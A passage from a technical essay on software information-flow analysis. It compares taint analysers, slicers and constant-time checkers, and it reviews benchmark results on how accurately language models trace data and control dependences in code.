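| 1 | `part` | `part`, `prev` | `part` |
| 2 | `part`, `prev` | `part`, `prev`, `path` | `part`, `prev` |
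| 3 | `part`, `prev`, `path` | `part`, `prev`, `path` | `part`, `prev`, `path` |

In round 1, `prev` is still clean when line 7 uses it to build `path`. Line 8 then marks `prev`, and the mark follows the arrow back to the top of the loop, so line 7 marks `path` in round 2. In round 3 the mark leaves the loop and reaches `open`, the analyser reports the flow, and a fourth round adds no marks.

To track the secret, the analyser runs again with only `key` marked and `log` as the sink. Line 9 tests the key but assigns nothing. Line 10 sets `tag` to the constant "staff", which is unmarked. No other line uses `key`, so the mark never spreads and the analyser reports no flow to the log, although anyone who reads the log can tell whether the key begins with "A".

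Taint analysis works roughly like a slicer with every control dependence deleted from its graph. The slicer found three of the four possible flows in `handle`, and the taint analyser finds one. It misses the leak of the key and the request's influence on whether the log receives an entry, though few auditors would care about the second.

### What the analyser takes on trust

The programmer could fix `handle` by adding a line before line 12 that returns early unless `path` is on a list of public files. If the analyser recognises this check as a sanitiser, it removes the mark from `path` wherever the check succeeds, and the warning disappears. A slicer has no sanitisers, so it would still report that `path` depends on the request, which is true but no longer a problem.

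The analyser does not check whether a sanitiser is right for its sink. If someone lists the wrong sanitiser, the analyser drops every flow that passes through it.

Library calls need the same kind of trust. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026) explain in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* that taint analysers rely on hand-written summaries of library functions instead of examining their code. "A call without a summary propagates nothing," they write. For example, if `split` had no summary, `part` would stay clean at line 6 and the analyser would also miss the flow to `open`. The sound default for slicing is the opposite. Cao and colleagues describe the taint analysers' default as a deliberate choice to give up soundness in order to get fewer false alarms and handle larger programs.

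### Why most tools ignore control dependence

Tracking control dependence can produce an enormous number of false alarms. In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues ran a checker that follows both kinds of dependence on six pieces of Java security code. Three of these log users in over a network, and three encrypt or hash data. The researchers marked passwords and keys as secret, then examined the 887 alarms by hand. They give some of their results as percentages, so several of these counts are approximate:

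| Cause of the alarm | Alarms | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependence | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Ordinary conditions | 25 | about 18 | about 7 |
| Possible exceptions | 845 | about 127 | about 718 |

On this code, a taint analyser would have raised 17 alarms, all of them correct, and missed 145 of the 162 real leaks. The full checker found those 145 too, but someone had to pick them out from 725 false alarms.

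Exceptions caused nearly all the false alarms. If a line runs only when a test on a secret turns out a certain way, a crash on that line reveals the result. The checker therefore raised an alarm for every such line unless it could prove that the line never fails, which it rarely could. A tool that tracked ordinary conditions but ignored exceptions would have raised 42 alarms, about 35 of them real. It would also catch the leak in `handle`, which goes through an ordinary condition. King and colleagues similarly suggest keeping all the alarms but listing explicit flows first and exceptions last.

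These figures probably overstate how much a typical audit would miss. The researchers chose code where they expected implicit leaks to be common, and they counted a leak as real if the program could take the path in question, even if the leak was harmless.

*Liberalizing Dependency* (2010) argues that tools can reasonably be designed to ignore implicit flows, because access checks and exception handling routinely cause them, and because explicit flows are more attractive to attackers, since one attack works for any value. In `handle`, a request can name any file directly in `/srv`, while a log entry usually reveals a small fraction of a bit about the key.

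*An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) tested how much omitting implicit flows matters on 56 programs with known security problems. Following explicit flows was enough to detect most of the problems. The exceptions were some programs that spy on a browser's user, where a condition on private information decides what the program sends out. Including implicit flows increased the build-up of marked data by more than 40% and required the analyser to track about 2.5 times as many operations.

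These results conflict less than they seem to, because King and colleagues studied only secrets, while 39 of the 56 JavaScript programs had problems with untrusted input. An attacker who wants to choose a file usually needs their own text to arrive intact, which normally takes data dependence, but a secret can be collected through a series of yes-or-no answers. Ignoring control dependence therefore greatly weakens an audit for secrets but has a fairly small effect on an audit for untrusted inputs.

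Taint analysis can still miss some effects of untrusted inputs. *Neutaint* (2019) describes a variable in TinyXML, a small program for reading XML files, that depends on the input only through conditions, so ordinary taint trackers miss it. They would also miss the output of a decoder that tests each incoming character and appends the matching constant, because the decoder would copy an attacker's entire text without any data dependence.

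### Constant-time checkers

Cryptographers are much stricter about conditions, because attackers can extract keys by timing a program. Their usual rule, the constant-time policy, forbids branches and memory addresses that depend on a secret. A checker for this policy marks the secrets, as a taint analyser does, but treats every condition and memory address as a sink. In `handle`, it would flag line 9 as soon as the test used the key, without tracing the effect through `tag` to the log. Code that obeys the policy has no implicit flows from its secrets, since no condition depends on them.

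Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025), in *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, define the policy as a form of noninterference. Let B(r, k) be the full record of the conditions a program evaluates and the addresses it uses, with their values, when the request is r and the key is k. The program is constant-time with respect to the key if

B(r, k₁) = B(r, k₂) for every request r and every pair of keys k₁ and k₂.

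Most software could not follow this rule, because even a login page has to branch on whether the password was right. The checkers also make errors. In *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025) ran several on 302 versions of 15 proposed digital-signature schemes. One of them, TIMECOP, labels the secret key as uninitialised memory and runs the program under a debugging tool that warns when a branch or address depends on such memory. In a subset the researchers checked by hand, 67% of TIMECOP's alerts were false. All the alerts from BINSEC/Rel2, a slower tool that analyses the compiled code symbolically, were real.

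A clean result from either tool would not have proved a scheme safe, because TIMECOP checks only the path the program takes in a particular run, and the researchers had BINSEC/Rel2 treat only one byte of each key as secret.

### A leak that the compiler adds

TIMECOP and BINSEC/Rel2 both examine compiled programs, because a compiler can add a leak that the source code does not contain. CVE-2024-37880 is an example. It affects Kyber, an encryption scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which is now a standard under the name ML-KEM. A function in Kyber's reference code turns each bit of a secret message into a number, either 0 or 1665. The obvious way to write this is with an `if`, but that would be a branch on a secret, so the programmers used arithmetic:

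mask = −bit

number = mask AND 1665

The computer stores −0 as all zeros and −1 as all ones, so a bitwise AND of the mask with 1665 gives 0 or 1665. The source code has the same operations in both cases.

Purnal (2024) reported in *Compiler-introduced timing leak in Kyber reference implementation* that recent versions of the compiler Clang undo this precaution. According to PQShield, which discovered the problem, Clang detects that the mask has only two possible values and emits a branch on the secret bit because it estimates that a branch will be faster. Purnal's demonstration recovered a secret key in less than ten minutes on a laptop by timing complete decryption operations.

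The source contains no branch on the secret, so even a perfect analysis of it would find none. A person or a model that knows how Clang compiles such code might suspect a problem, but could not confirm it from the source alone, since the branch appears only with certain compiler versions and options. Translating the compiled program back into readable code can hide the leak again. When Arranz-Olmos and colleagues tried this with a standard decompiler, it replaced the branch with a harmless conditional move. A constant-time checker then correctly approved the decompiled code, although the compiled program still leaked.

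Such leaks also occur outside Kyber. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of two compilers, ran the results with different keys and compared what the processor did. In 44,604 experiments, they found leaks on all six types of processor they tested, including some in code whose source came with a formal proof that it had none. The cryptographer D. J. Bernstein, replying to Purnal's report, recommends automated analysis of the compiled program as the best general defence for portable code.

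This audit excludes timing, so the Kyber leak would not count as a missed flow. But the leak does limit what any source code review can guarantee, whether a slicer or a model does it.

### How many real flaws the tools find

Toolmakers seldom measure how many flaws their tools miss. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static security analysers, found only 39 papers that report recall, the share of real flaws that a tool detects. The evaluations in 182 papers included a count of the flaws found, but such a count doesn't show how many the tool missed.

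The largest recent test is *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), which ran three analysers on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 repaired versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. It counted any security alarm in the files that the repair changed. The 2026 release of CodeQL, the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning, raised an alarm on 20.7% of the vulnerable versions and 21.3% of the repaired ones, so an alarm was almost no help in telling whether the known flaw was present.

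Even 20.7% is probably too high, because an alarm can be in the right file for the wrong reason. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, an earlier CodeQL release gave the same overflow warning before and after an unrelated repair, which added a check for an empty header. But a repaired file may contain other real flaws, so some alarms on repaired versions are presumably correct. The test also covers much more than taint analysis, because many flaws in C are memory errors that require different methods.

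Other studies also report low detection rates. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) found that C analysers missed between 47% and 80% of the flaws in a benchmark of real programs. AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* describes a 2026 benchmark in which the best conventional analyser, Snyk Code, found 12.1% of the known flaws, though AISLE is a vendor with a stake in the result.

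False alarms are also common. On average, 80.3% of the warnings from analysers for Rust code were false, according to *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* (2026). That figure is a share of all warnings, while the 21.3% for CodeQL is a share of repaired versions, so the two are not comparable.

### Missing information and faulty tracing

A tool that traces well can still have a low detection rate. Tang and colleagues list four reasons why an analyser may report nothing: it did not scan the file, it could not parse the code, it had no rule for the flaw, or it found no path from source to sink. Only the last can be a failure of tracing. In their test, Semgrep, which mostly matches patterns in code, gave warnings about parsing problems or timeouts in 79% of its runs, yet every run ended with the status "success".

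When a tool misses a flow, the cause is usually a gap in its library summaries. Of 70 missed flows that Cao and colleagues investigated in CodeQL's JavaScript analysis, 67 came from such gaps and three from the core tracing. These cases were not a random sample of everything CodeQL misses, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (2024) reports a similar pattern in general-purpose analysers. Of 350 past errors in three tools, it attributes 125 to cases the developers had not provided for and only three to data-flow analysis.

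*An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) classifies the causes of 500 manually confirmed false alarms in Java programs. In 36.6% of them, CodeQL missed a sanitiser or some other constraint on the value. In another 29.4%, the code ran in a setting where the flow was harmless, and in 27.6% CodeQL lacked information about which parts of the system to trust. CodeQL had usually matched the intended pattern, so most errors came from its assumptions about the context.

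A person or language model that knows a library can write the missing summary, and the tracing algorithm will then use it correctly every time. But no summary will reveal the leak in `handle`, because the analyser does not follow the condition at line 9.

### What "deterministic" promises

Taint analysers, like slicers, are deterministic, so one that misses the flow from `key` to the log will miss it on every run, for every user. Running a model reviewer again may catch a flow that it missed the first time. If it misses a given flow in one run in ten, as assumed earlier, four independent runs would all miss that flow only once in 10,000 attempts. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because some flows are hard to follow every time, so repetition will help less than this.

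Updates can also change a deterministic tool's answer. Tang and colleagues cite an experiment with 114 versions of CodeQL on 3,993 known flaws, in which 21 flaws detected by one version were missed after a version change. Time limits can change the answer too, since a slow computer may run out of time on code that a faster one can finish. An auditor who relies on a report of "no flow" should therefore record the tool's version and settings, and any files it failed to parse or finish.

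## How accurately language models trace dependencies

When a slicer or taint analyser misses a flow, an auditor can usually look up the cause, such as a call to `eval` or a missing library summary. Nobody has a list of such causes for language models, so auditors can only learn how well a model traces dependencies by testing it. The most detailed test is CORE, a set of dependency questions that Xie and colleagues published in 2025.

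CORE contains 12,553 questions about data dependence, control dependence and information flow in 180 functions. The functions are solutions to programming-contest problems and run from 21 to 100 lines. None of them calls another function in the same program, so a model never has to follow a value through a helper such as `trim`. In slightly more than half of the questions, the dependency does not exist.

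Six of the ten models that Xie and colleagues tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each prompt defined the type of dependency and explained five to seven small examples. The prompts for data dependence also included an instruction to assume, as a slicer does, that every condition could go either way. The right answer therefore depends on the program's text and not on what the program can actually do, and a model loses a point if it answers "no dependency" because no run can take a certain route.

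### From yes or no to a complete list

The easiest of CORE's three tasks is to say whether one variable or line depends on another, directly or through a chain. For `handle`, a question might be whether `path` at line 7 has a data dependence on `part` at line 6. It does, through `prev`.

F1, the score for this task, combines precision (the share of reported dependencies that are real) and recall (the share of real dependencies that the model reports).

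F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model judges the four source-sink pairs in `handle`. It correctly reports that the request influences the path and that the key influences the log. It misses the request's influence on the log and wrongly reports that the key influences the path. Two of its three reports are correct, and it found two of the three real flows, so precision, recall and F1 are all 67%.

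A model that answers "yes" must also give a trace. For the question about `path`, the trace goes from `part` (line 6) to `prev` (line 8) to `path` (line 7). Every link has to be a direct dependency, so a model that omits `prev` fails even if it gets both ends right.

The hardest task is to list everything the target depends on. For the data dependences of `path` at line 7, the list contains `req`, `name`, `part` and both assignments to `prev`. Only an exact match counts, so a model that leaves out the assignment at line 5, which only ever supplies an empty string, gets no credit for the rest.

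The overall scores come from a smaller set of 1,584 questions:

| Model | Yes or no (F1) | Correct trace | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.6% | 72.8% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7% | 84.0% | 50.3% |
| o4-mini | 86.7% | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.2% | 58.4% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.1% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 80.3% | 52.3% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 77.3% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
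| DeepSeek V3 | 75.8% | 41.1% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 43.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

Answering "yes" to every question would give an F1 score of about 64%, so the lowest scores in the first column are worse than they look. The top two models scored far higher, but they gave a complete list only about half the time or less. For information flow alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lists were complete in 26.7% of cases and o3's in 15.6%.

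The three columns measure different things, so the drop from one to the next needs some care. Xie and colleagues define the trace score as a share of the dependencies that a model reports, but their figures fit a share of all the real ones. For example, Gemini found 64 of the 69 data dependences in C and C++, and its trace score there is 92.75%, which is 64 divided by 69. A dependency that the model missed therefore counts as a failed trace too. Dividing the trace score by recall removes this effect and gives the share of detected dependencies with a correct trace:

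| Model | Data dependence | Control dependence | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 96% | 72% |
| o3 | 93% | 86% | 58% |

When Gemini found a data or control dependence, it nearly always explained it correctly. Most of its trouble was with information flow, where a trace can combine data and control dependences.

Even there, the better models rarely invented a link. About 1% of the links in Gemini's information-flow traces, and between 3% and 4% of those in o3's, joined two variables with no flow between them. They skipped steps much more often, as in the trace that went straight from `part` to `path`. Some of these skips may come from a tendency to summarise, though the instructions required every step. Among the weaker models, invented links made up more than a fifth of GPT-4o's information-flow links and about a third of Llama's.

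The scores for complete lists are low partly because the lists are long. On average, a target in CORE has 4 sources for control dependence, 7.7 for data dependence and 17 for information flow. A reviewer with an independent 95% chance of finding each of 17 sources would find them all only 42% of the time. Although Gemini scored only 26.7% for complete lists, it found about 90% of the sources of information flow on average, and about 93% of the sources it listed were real. It still leaves out one or two sources from a typical list.

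### Missed flows and false alarms

F1 treats a missed flow and a false alarm as equally bad, and so it can give similar scores to models with opposite faults. The precision and recall that Xie and colleagues report make it possible to work out both error rates. These are the rates for the 4,287 questions about information flow in the full set:

| Model | F1 | Real flows missed | Unconnected pairs reported as flows |
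|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 5% | 6% |
| o3 | 93% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 | 80% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 16% | 41% |
| Qwen3 235B | 70% | 45% | 3% |

Qwen3 rarely reported a flow that didn't exist, but it missed nearly half the real ones. GPT-4o missed far fewer, but it reported a flow for 41% of the pairs that had none. Their F1 scores alone would not reveal this difference.

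The wording of the request also affects which errors the models make. When Xie and colleagues asked for a yes or no without a trace, the models said "yes" less often, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more dependencies.

### What makes a dependency hard to trace

The largest effect in CORE is the drop in F1 score on reverse-order questions, where the source comes after the target in the text. Claude 3.7's score fell furthest, by 49.5 points.

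The share of correct traces also fell as the number of `if`, `while` and `for` statements in a function increased, by 24.4 to 44.6 percentage points depending on the model. Early exits, such as the `return` at line 3 of `handle`, lowered the share of complete lists by up to 21.7 points.

Function length had a smaller effect. The share of correct traces was 8.9 to 15.8 percentage points lower for functions of 81 to 100 lines than for functions of 21 to 40 lines.

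These effects overlap, since a long function usually has more conditions than a short one, and a dependency that runs backward through the text usually involves a loop. Xie and colleagues compared different questions in each case, so their figures cannot separate the effect of line order from the effect of loops, for example.

Some better-controlled experiments used the same questions but changed the rest of the prompt. Normally the model received the whole file, up to 300 lines long, with an instruction to look at one function. Removing the rest of the file improved scores by up to 5.7 points. Irrelevant code therefore causes errors by itself, at least in these models, whereas a slicer working within one function ignores the rest of the file. In another experiment, Claude 3.7 received 4 to 20 additional solved questions similar to the one it had to answer, and its scores fell as the number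 of examples increased.

CORE's questions are also somewhat harder than randomly chosen ones, because Xie and colleagues looked for long dependency chains and plausible wrong answers. When they gave Claude 3.5 a random set of 400 questions about information flow, its F1 score was 1 to 3.5 points higher, depending on the programming language, and its trace score was 2 to 6 points higher. Choosing harder questions therefore explains only a small part of the errors.

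None of this evidence covers functions longer than 100 lines. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tests longer programs, but for a different skill. Models had to say whether a program has a certain property, such as always finishing or never calling a particular error function. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models remained accurate when the property held but became much worse at detecting violations. If the same pattern applies to dependencies, models' errors on longer functions will mainly be missed flows, but nobody has shown that it does.

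### Asking for a whole slice

A backward slice is a complete list of statements, so a test that asks for one resembles CORE's hardest task. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues asked four models to slice their 100 Java programs, which came from the puzzle website LeetCode. The best of the four was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Its results depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Dependence accuracy | Exact match |
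|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30.9% | 0% |
| One solved example | 54.1% | 4.0% |
| One solved example with its reasoning | 60.8% | 7.3% |

Dependence accuracy is the share of the correct dependencies that the model's slice includes. The slice of `handle` for `path` has eight lines (1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12), so an answer that omits lines 3 and 5 has six of the eight, or 75%. Adding lines 4 and 9 by mistake would not lower the score, because extra lines aren't counted, so a model could get 100% by returning the entire program. Even on this lenient measure, GPT-4o left out almost 40% of the correct dependencies.

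Some of those omissions are probably disagreements about what belongs in a slice. A single example raised GPT-4o's score from 30.9% to 54.1%. One example is unlikely to teach a model to trace dependencies, but it does show which lines count as correct. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues found errors in import statements and class declarations, among other places. A Java program may need these to compile, but an auditor would not normally count them as carrying a secret.

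Complex control flow, such as nested loops and conditions, was the most common cause of error, behind 39 of GPT-4o's 92 imperfect slices. Other causes included single conditions, loops, calls to library methods, ambiguous code, and limits of the model itself, such as output in the wrong format. In 78 cases the error was in a variable declaration or assignment, as expected, since slices consist largely of assignments.

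These categories describe the code around each error but do not establish why the model made it, and at least one of the published examples is doubtful. In that example, a loop goes through a list of numbers, adds half of each to `sum`, and puts the negative of each into `queue`. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues expected the slice for `queue` to include the line that updates `sum`, and they count its omission as an error. But nothing in the fragment they print flows from `sum` to `queue`, so omitting the line is correct unless code elsewhere in the program connects the two.

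The researchers then used their categories to try to improve accuracy. A new example with the most common difficulties raised GPT-4o's dependence accuracy by about 4 points. Telling the model where and why it had gone wrong, then letting it try again, raised accuracy by 3.9 points. Both gains are small, and the feedback required a person who already knew the right answer.

### Models trained to slice

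Training makes a much larger difference than prompting. In *SLICEFORMER*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 with a small model they trained to produce slices. The test programs were short, averaging 19 lines in Java and 26 in Python.

| Model | Parameters | Exact match, Java | Exact match, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, best prompt | not public | 14% | 13% |
| Qwen3, trained on slices | 8 billion | 81% | 72% |
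| CodeT5+, trained on slices | 0.7 billion | 87% | 77% |
| SLICEFORMER | 0.7 billion | 92% | 83% |

SLICEFORMER is a version of CodeT5+ that was trained on two data-flow tasks before it was trained on slices. One task was to reorder statements without breaking a data dependence, and the other was to fill in hidden code at either end of a data dependence. Its slices can contain only words and symbols from the original program, so it cannot make up a variable name. The two tasks and this restriction contributed 5 or 6 points of its lead over GPT-5, and ordinary training on solved examples accounts for the rest.

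The comparison exaggerates how much worse GPT-5 is at tracing dependencies, because exact match penalises any departure from the conventions of one slicing tool. For example, two correct tools might disagree about whether the slice for `path` should include line 12, where the function uses `path` but doesn't change it. The trained models learned such conventions from tens of thousands of slices made by the same tools that produced the test answers. GPT-5 had to infer them from its instructions and at most a few examples. It also had to copy out the code of the slice, so a single miscopied name would make an otherwise correct answer count as wrong.

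GPT-5's dependence accuracy for Java was 60.3%, though, so conventions about extra lines cannot explain its whole shortfall. A more likely handicap is how little it reasoned. He et al. report an average of 1.16 seconds per answer, and GPT-5 can spend far longer on a hard problem. They also seem to have tested it on only about 100 programs per language, since all its exact-match scores are whole percentages.

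The trained models' scores may not carry over to other code. In He and colleagues' test, NS-Slicer, an earlier trained model, matched between 82% and 86% of the Java slices exactly. On the 100 LeetCode programs that Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues used, it matched none exactly and could not process 15% of the programs. Both tests used JavaSlicer as the starting point for their correct answers, so different slicing conventions are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues suggest that differences in program complexity and their own preparation of the code may have contributed. SLICEFORMER could have the same weakness, because He and colleagues tested it only on programs from the collection that supplied its training examples.

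A model can also do better without new training if a program organises its work. *SLICEMATE* (2025) uses several GPT-4o agents that keep a running list of the dependencies they find. It produced more accurate slices than the other tools in its test, and its lead was greatest on large programs. But when a slice covered several files, every tool usually failed to match the correct answer exactly.

### What the scores leave out

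No model in CORE or the prompted slicing tests is newer than 2025. The leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on CORE or any direct test of slicing, so their accuracy at tracing dependencies is unmeasured. The older scores rose quickly and should not be treated as a fixed limit on what language models can do. Claude 3.5, from June 2024, correctly traced 49.4% of the dependencies in CORE's smaller set, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from May 2025 correctly traced 84.0%.

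CORE's token limits may also have lowered some models' scores. Xie and colleagues limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, and gave Claude 3.7 only 1,024 tokens for its reasoning. CORE's most striking result, Claude 3.7's 49.5-point drop on reverse-order questions, therefore comes from a model with a small reasoning budget.

Test settings can greatly affect a model's score. In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write two new versions of CORE's test for control dependence and ran both on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both versions used the same prompts and 489 questions, but only one kept the limit of 2,048 tokens. Gemini's F1 score was 80.2% with the limit and 94.6% without it, compared with 92.5% in the original test.

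Gemini's hidden reasoning counts toward the token limit, so the model can run out of tokens before it answers. Benjelloun and colleagues attribute most of the 14-point difference in F1 score to 15 invalid answers, all in the version with the limit. But 15 failures among 489 questions could lower the score by only three or four points, so most of the difference remains unexplained. The experiment still shows that one model's score on the same questions can vary by 14 points for reasons unrelated to its ability to trace dependencies.

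The models in CORE also worked without tools. A model allowed to run code could compare two runs of `handle` with different keys, or write and run a slicer. CORE measures what a model can do by reading alone. That makes it a fair test of whether a model can replace a slicer, but not of everything a model reviewer could do in practice.

Two tests from 2026 come closest to filling the gap, though neither measures data or control dependence. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tests whether models can identify which functions call which others in programs from real software projects. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older model that the researchers trained for this task, reached an F1 score of 71.2%, within 1.7 points of the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, which had no special training. One common error was reporting calls from branches that the program had not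 taken. The benchmark gets its correct answers by running each program, so it counts such a call as wrong even if another input would trigger it. A slicer would have to include that call, which would be correct for an audit.

The other test is *CoRE*, the 2026 benchmark with a name similar to that of Xie and colleagues' question set. GPT-5 scored 87.9% on consistency across different implementations of the same program, but only 26.4% on questions about intermediate steps. It scored zero on those questions when it had to answer without reasoning first. Like the models that Xie and colleagues tested, GPT-5 often got the answer right without being able to give the steps that lead to it.

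### Possible reasons for the backward weakness

Xie and colleagues suggest that models do badly on reverse-order questions because they are biased toward left-to-right reasoning. This fits the scores but is close to a restatement of them. A more specific explanation is possible because most models process text in order and, at each point, can draw only on what came before. When such a model processes line 7 of `handle`, it cannot yet use line 8. It can still connect the two lines when it writes its answer, since by then it has processed the whole function, but this takes extra computation that a forward dependency does not need.

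*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, describes a general weakness that could be relevant, called the reversal curse. A model that learns in training that A is B often can't answer what B is. The resemblance to tracing dependencies backward may be only superficial, because the reversal curse concerns memorised facts, while in an audit the code is in the model's input.

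The other weakness is position bias, a tendency to give text too much weight because of where it appears. According to the survey, models favour the beginning of a text because they read in one direction, and nearby text because of how they represent distance. In `handle`, a bias towards earlier text would lead a model to connect line 7 with line 5 and miss line 8. But the survey does not cover code, and Xie and colleagues did not test for position bias.

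The trained slicers provide a little evidence that reading a program in both directions helps a model slice it. CodeT5+, which reads the whole program in both directions before it writes anything, has 0.7 billion parameters. It matched more Java slices than Qwen3 with 8 billion or CodeLlama with 7 billion, both of which read only forward. However, He and colleagues used a less resource-intensive training method for the two larger models, which could also explain the difference. Qwen3 still matched 81% of the Java slices exactly, so reading only forward does not prevent a model from slicing short programs.

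A simpler possibility is that models guess based on common patterns. In most code, a value's source comes before its use, so it is usually right to assume that earlier lines affect later ones. Loops are an exception because a later line can affect an earlier one in the next iteration. If models are guessing this way, showing them an exception might help. Xie and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 by adding a solved example of a reverse dependency to the prompt, but the scores barely changed. In C, for instance, F1 went from 67.6% to 66.9%. However, these scores cover all the questions about data dependence, most of which probably involve forward dependencies, so they could hide an improvement on the reverse ones.

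Separating these explanations would require writing the same dependency in both orders. In `handle`, separate statements for a two-part name could replace the loop, so that the assignment to `prev` comes before the line that uses it. If models scored much higher on that version, the difficulty would lie in the loop or the order of the lines. A third version, with a loop but with the source before the target, would show which of the two was responsible. Without such an experiment, the cause of the well-established drop in scores on reverse-order questions remains uncertain.

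### Possible reasons for errors in long chains

Models do worse on long chains partly because errors accumulate. If a model gets each link right 95% of the time, independently, it gets a five-link chain right 77% of the time and a ten-link chain right 60% of the time. Any reviewer who works from memory, including a person, has this problem, but a slicer avoids it by following recorded links.

Control structures matter much more than length, and arithmetic does not explain why. One reason may be that each condition adds routes through the program, and a model has to track all of them to tell which assignments can reach a given line. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues' category of "complex control flow" fits this explanation. Both findings are correlations, though, and neither study changed the conditions in a function while keeping the rest the same.

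There is better evidence that written reasoning reduces these errors. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 come from the same company and have the same number of parameters, but only R1 reasons before it answers. R1 correctly traced 58.4% of the dependencies in CORE's smaller set, compared with 41.1% for V3. R1 was also trained differently, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. GPT-4o's dependence accuracy was nearly 7 points higher when the one solved example in its prompt included the reasoning. In *CoRE*, GPT-5's score on intermediate steps rose from zero to 26.4% when the prompt let it reason first. Writing down the intermediate steps gives a model a record of the links it has already found, which a slicer gets from its graph, but nothing ensures that the model's record is complete.

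## Whether tracing errors in tests mean missed flows in audits

CORE's hardest task requires more than an auditor needs. For `handle`, the auditor needs four yes-or-no answers about sources and sinks, and a model can get all four right even if it leaves out some of the variables in between. But auditing a large program involves thousands of such questions, and an attacker needs only one missed flow. The harm from a given error rate therefore depends on how many flows the audit has to find.

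### From errors per step to missed flows

If a model gets each step of a trace right with probability p, and its errors at different steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. For example, a model that is 95% accurate per step gets all of a ten-step trace right about 60% of the time.

A model can still report a flow when its trace contains an error. If it goes straight from `part` to `path` in `handle`, it has left out `prev`, but it still reports that the request reaches `open`. It misses the flow only if the error breaks the chain, for instance if it decides that `prev` is always empty. A program may also contain a second route from the same source to the same sink. If the model traces each of two ten-step routes correctly 60% of the time, and its errors on them are independent, it traces at least one correctly 84% of the time.

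The same formula can be run in reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete list of the sources of an information flow in 26.7% of CORE's cases, and a target had 17 sources on average. The accuracy per source that would produce this result is

p = 0.267^(1/17) ≈ 0.925

so a reviewer who is right about 92.5% of individual sources still gets nearly three lists in four wrong. This estimate is rough, because it treats every list as 17 entries long and ignores the lists that failed only because they contained an extra source. But it is close to the share of sources that Gemini actually found, which was about 90%.

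An auditor who wants to know about one source, such as `key`, faces a 7.5% risk that the model overlooks it, and not the 73% risk that the list contains an error somewhere. The risk grows with the number of real flows in the program:

| Real flows to find | Chance of finding them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | 2% |

With 20 real flows, the model misses 1.5 of them on average. If the errors cluster in a few difficult functions instead of occurring independently, that average stays the same, but the model finds every flow in more programs and misses several at once in others.

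CORE's low scores for complete lists are therefore weak evidence of whether a model will find a particular flow, but they suggest that it will rarely find every flow in a large program by reading alone. A model could do worse in an audit than on CORE, because flows in real programs often cross several functions and CORE's never do. It could also do better, because in an audit it can work in ways that CORE did not allow.

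### Dividing the work into functions

One way to shorten the chain is to ask the model about a single function at a time and let ordinary software join the answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMDFA*, did this in three stages:

1. The model writes a small program that picks out sources and sinks, and revises it until it makes no mistakes on a set of examples.
2. The model reads each function and reports which values flow from its inputs to its outputs, or to a sink inside it. The system joins these reports into chains.
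3. For each chain, the model writes a script that passes the conditions along the route to a theorem prover, which checks whether any run could satisfy them all.

The model traces dependencies itself only in the second stage. On small artificial programs with command-injection flaws, GPT-3.5 found 86% of the dependencies inside functions and 78% of the flaws, so some errors did accumulate between functions. Wang and colleagues then tried 80 known flows in real Android malware. They report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

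| Method | Real flows found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| LLMDFA with GPT-3.5 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 asked directly | 20 | 26 |
| CodeFuseQuery, a conventional analyser | 35 | 13 |

Dividing the work more than doubled the number of flows that the same model found, but the model still missed 31 of the 80 flows. One of these passed through a function with a `while` loop and exception handling, the kind of control structure that lowered scores in CORE. The conventional analyser missed more, mainly because it could not follow global variables and arrays. Wang and colleagues could not run the study's other conventional analyser, Pinpoint, because it needs code that compiles and they could not compile these apps.

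Several of the same researchers later built *RepoAudit* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which is cheaper to run. The model starts from a source and reads another function only if the value it is following goes there. It saves its results so that it doesn't analyse the same function twice. A parser then rejects any claimed step that contradicts the order in which statements run, and the model checks that the conditions along the whole route don't contradict each other.

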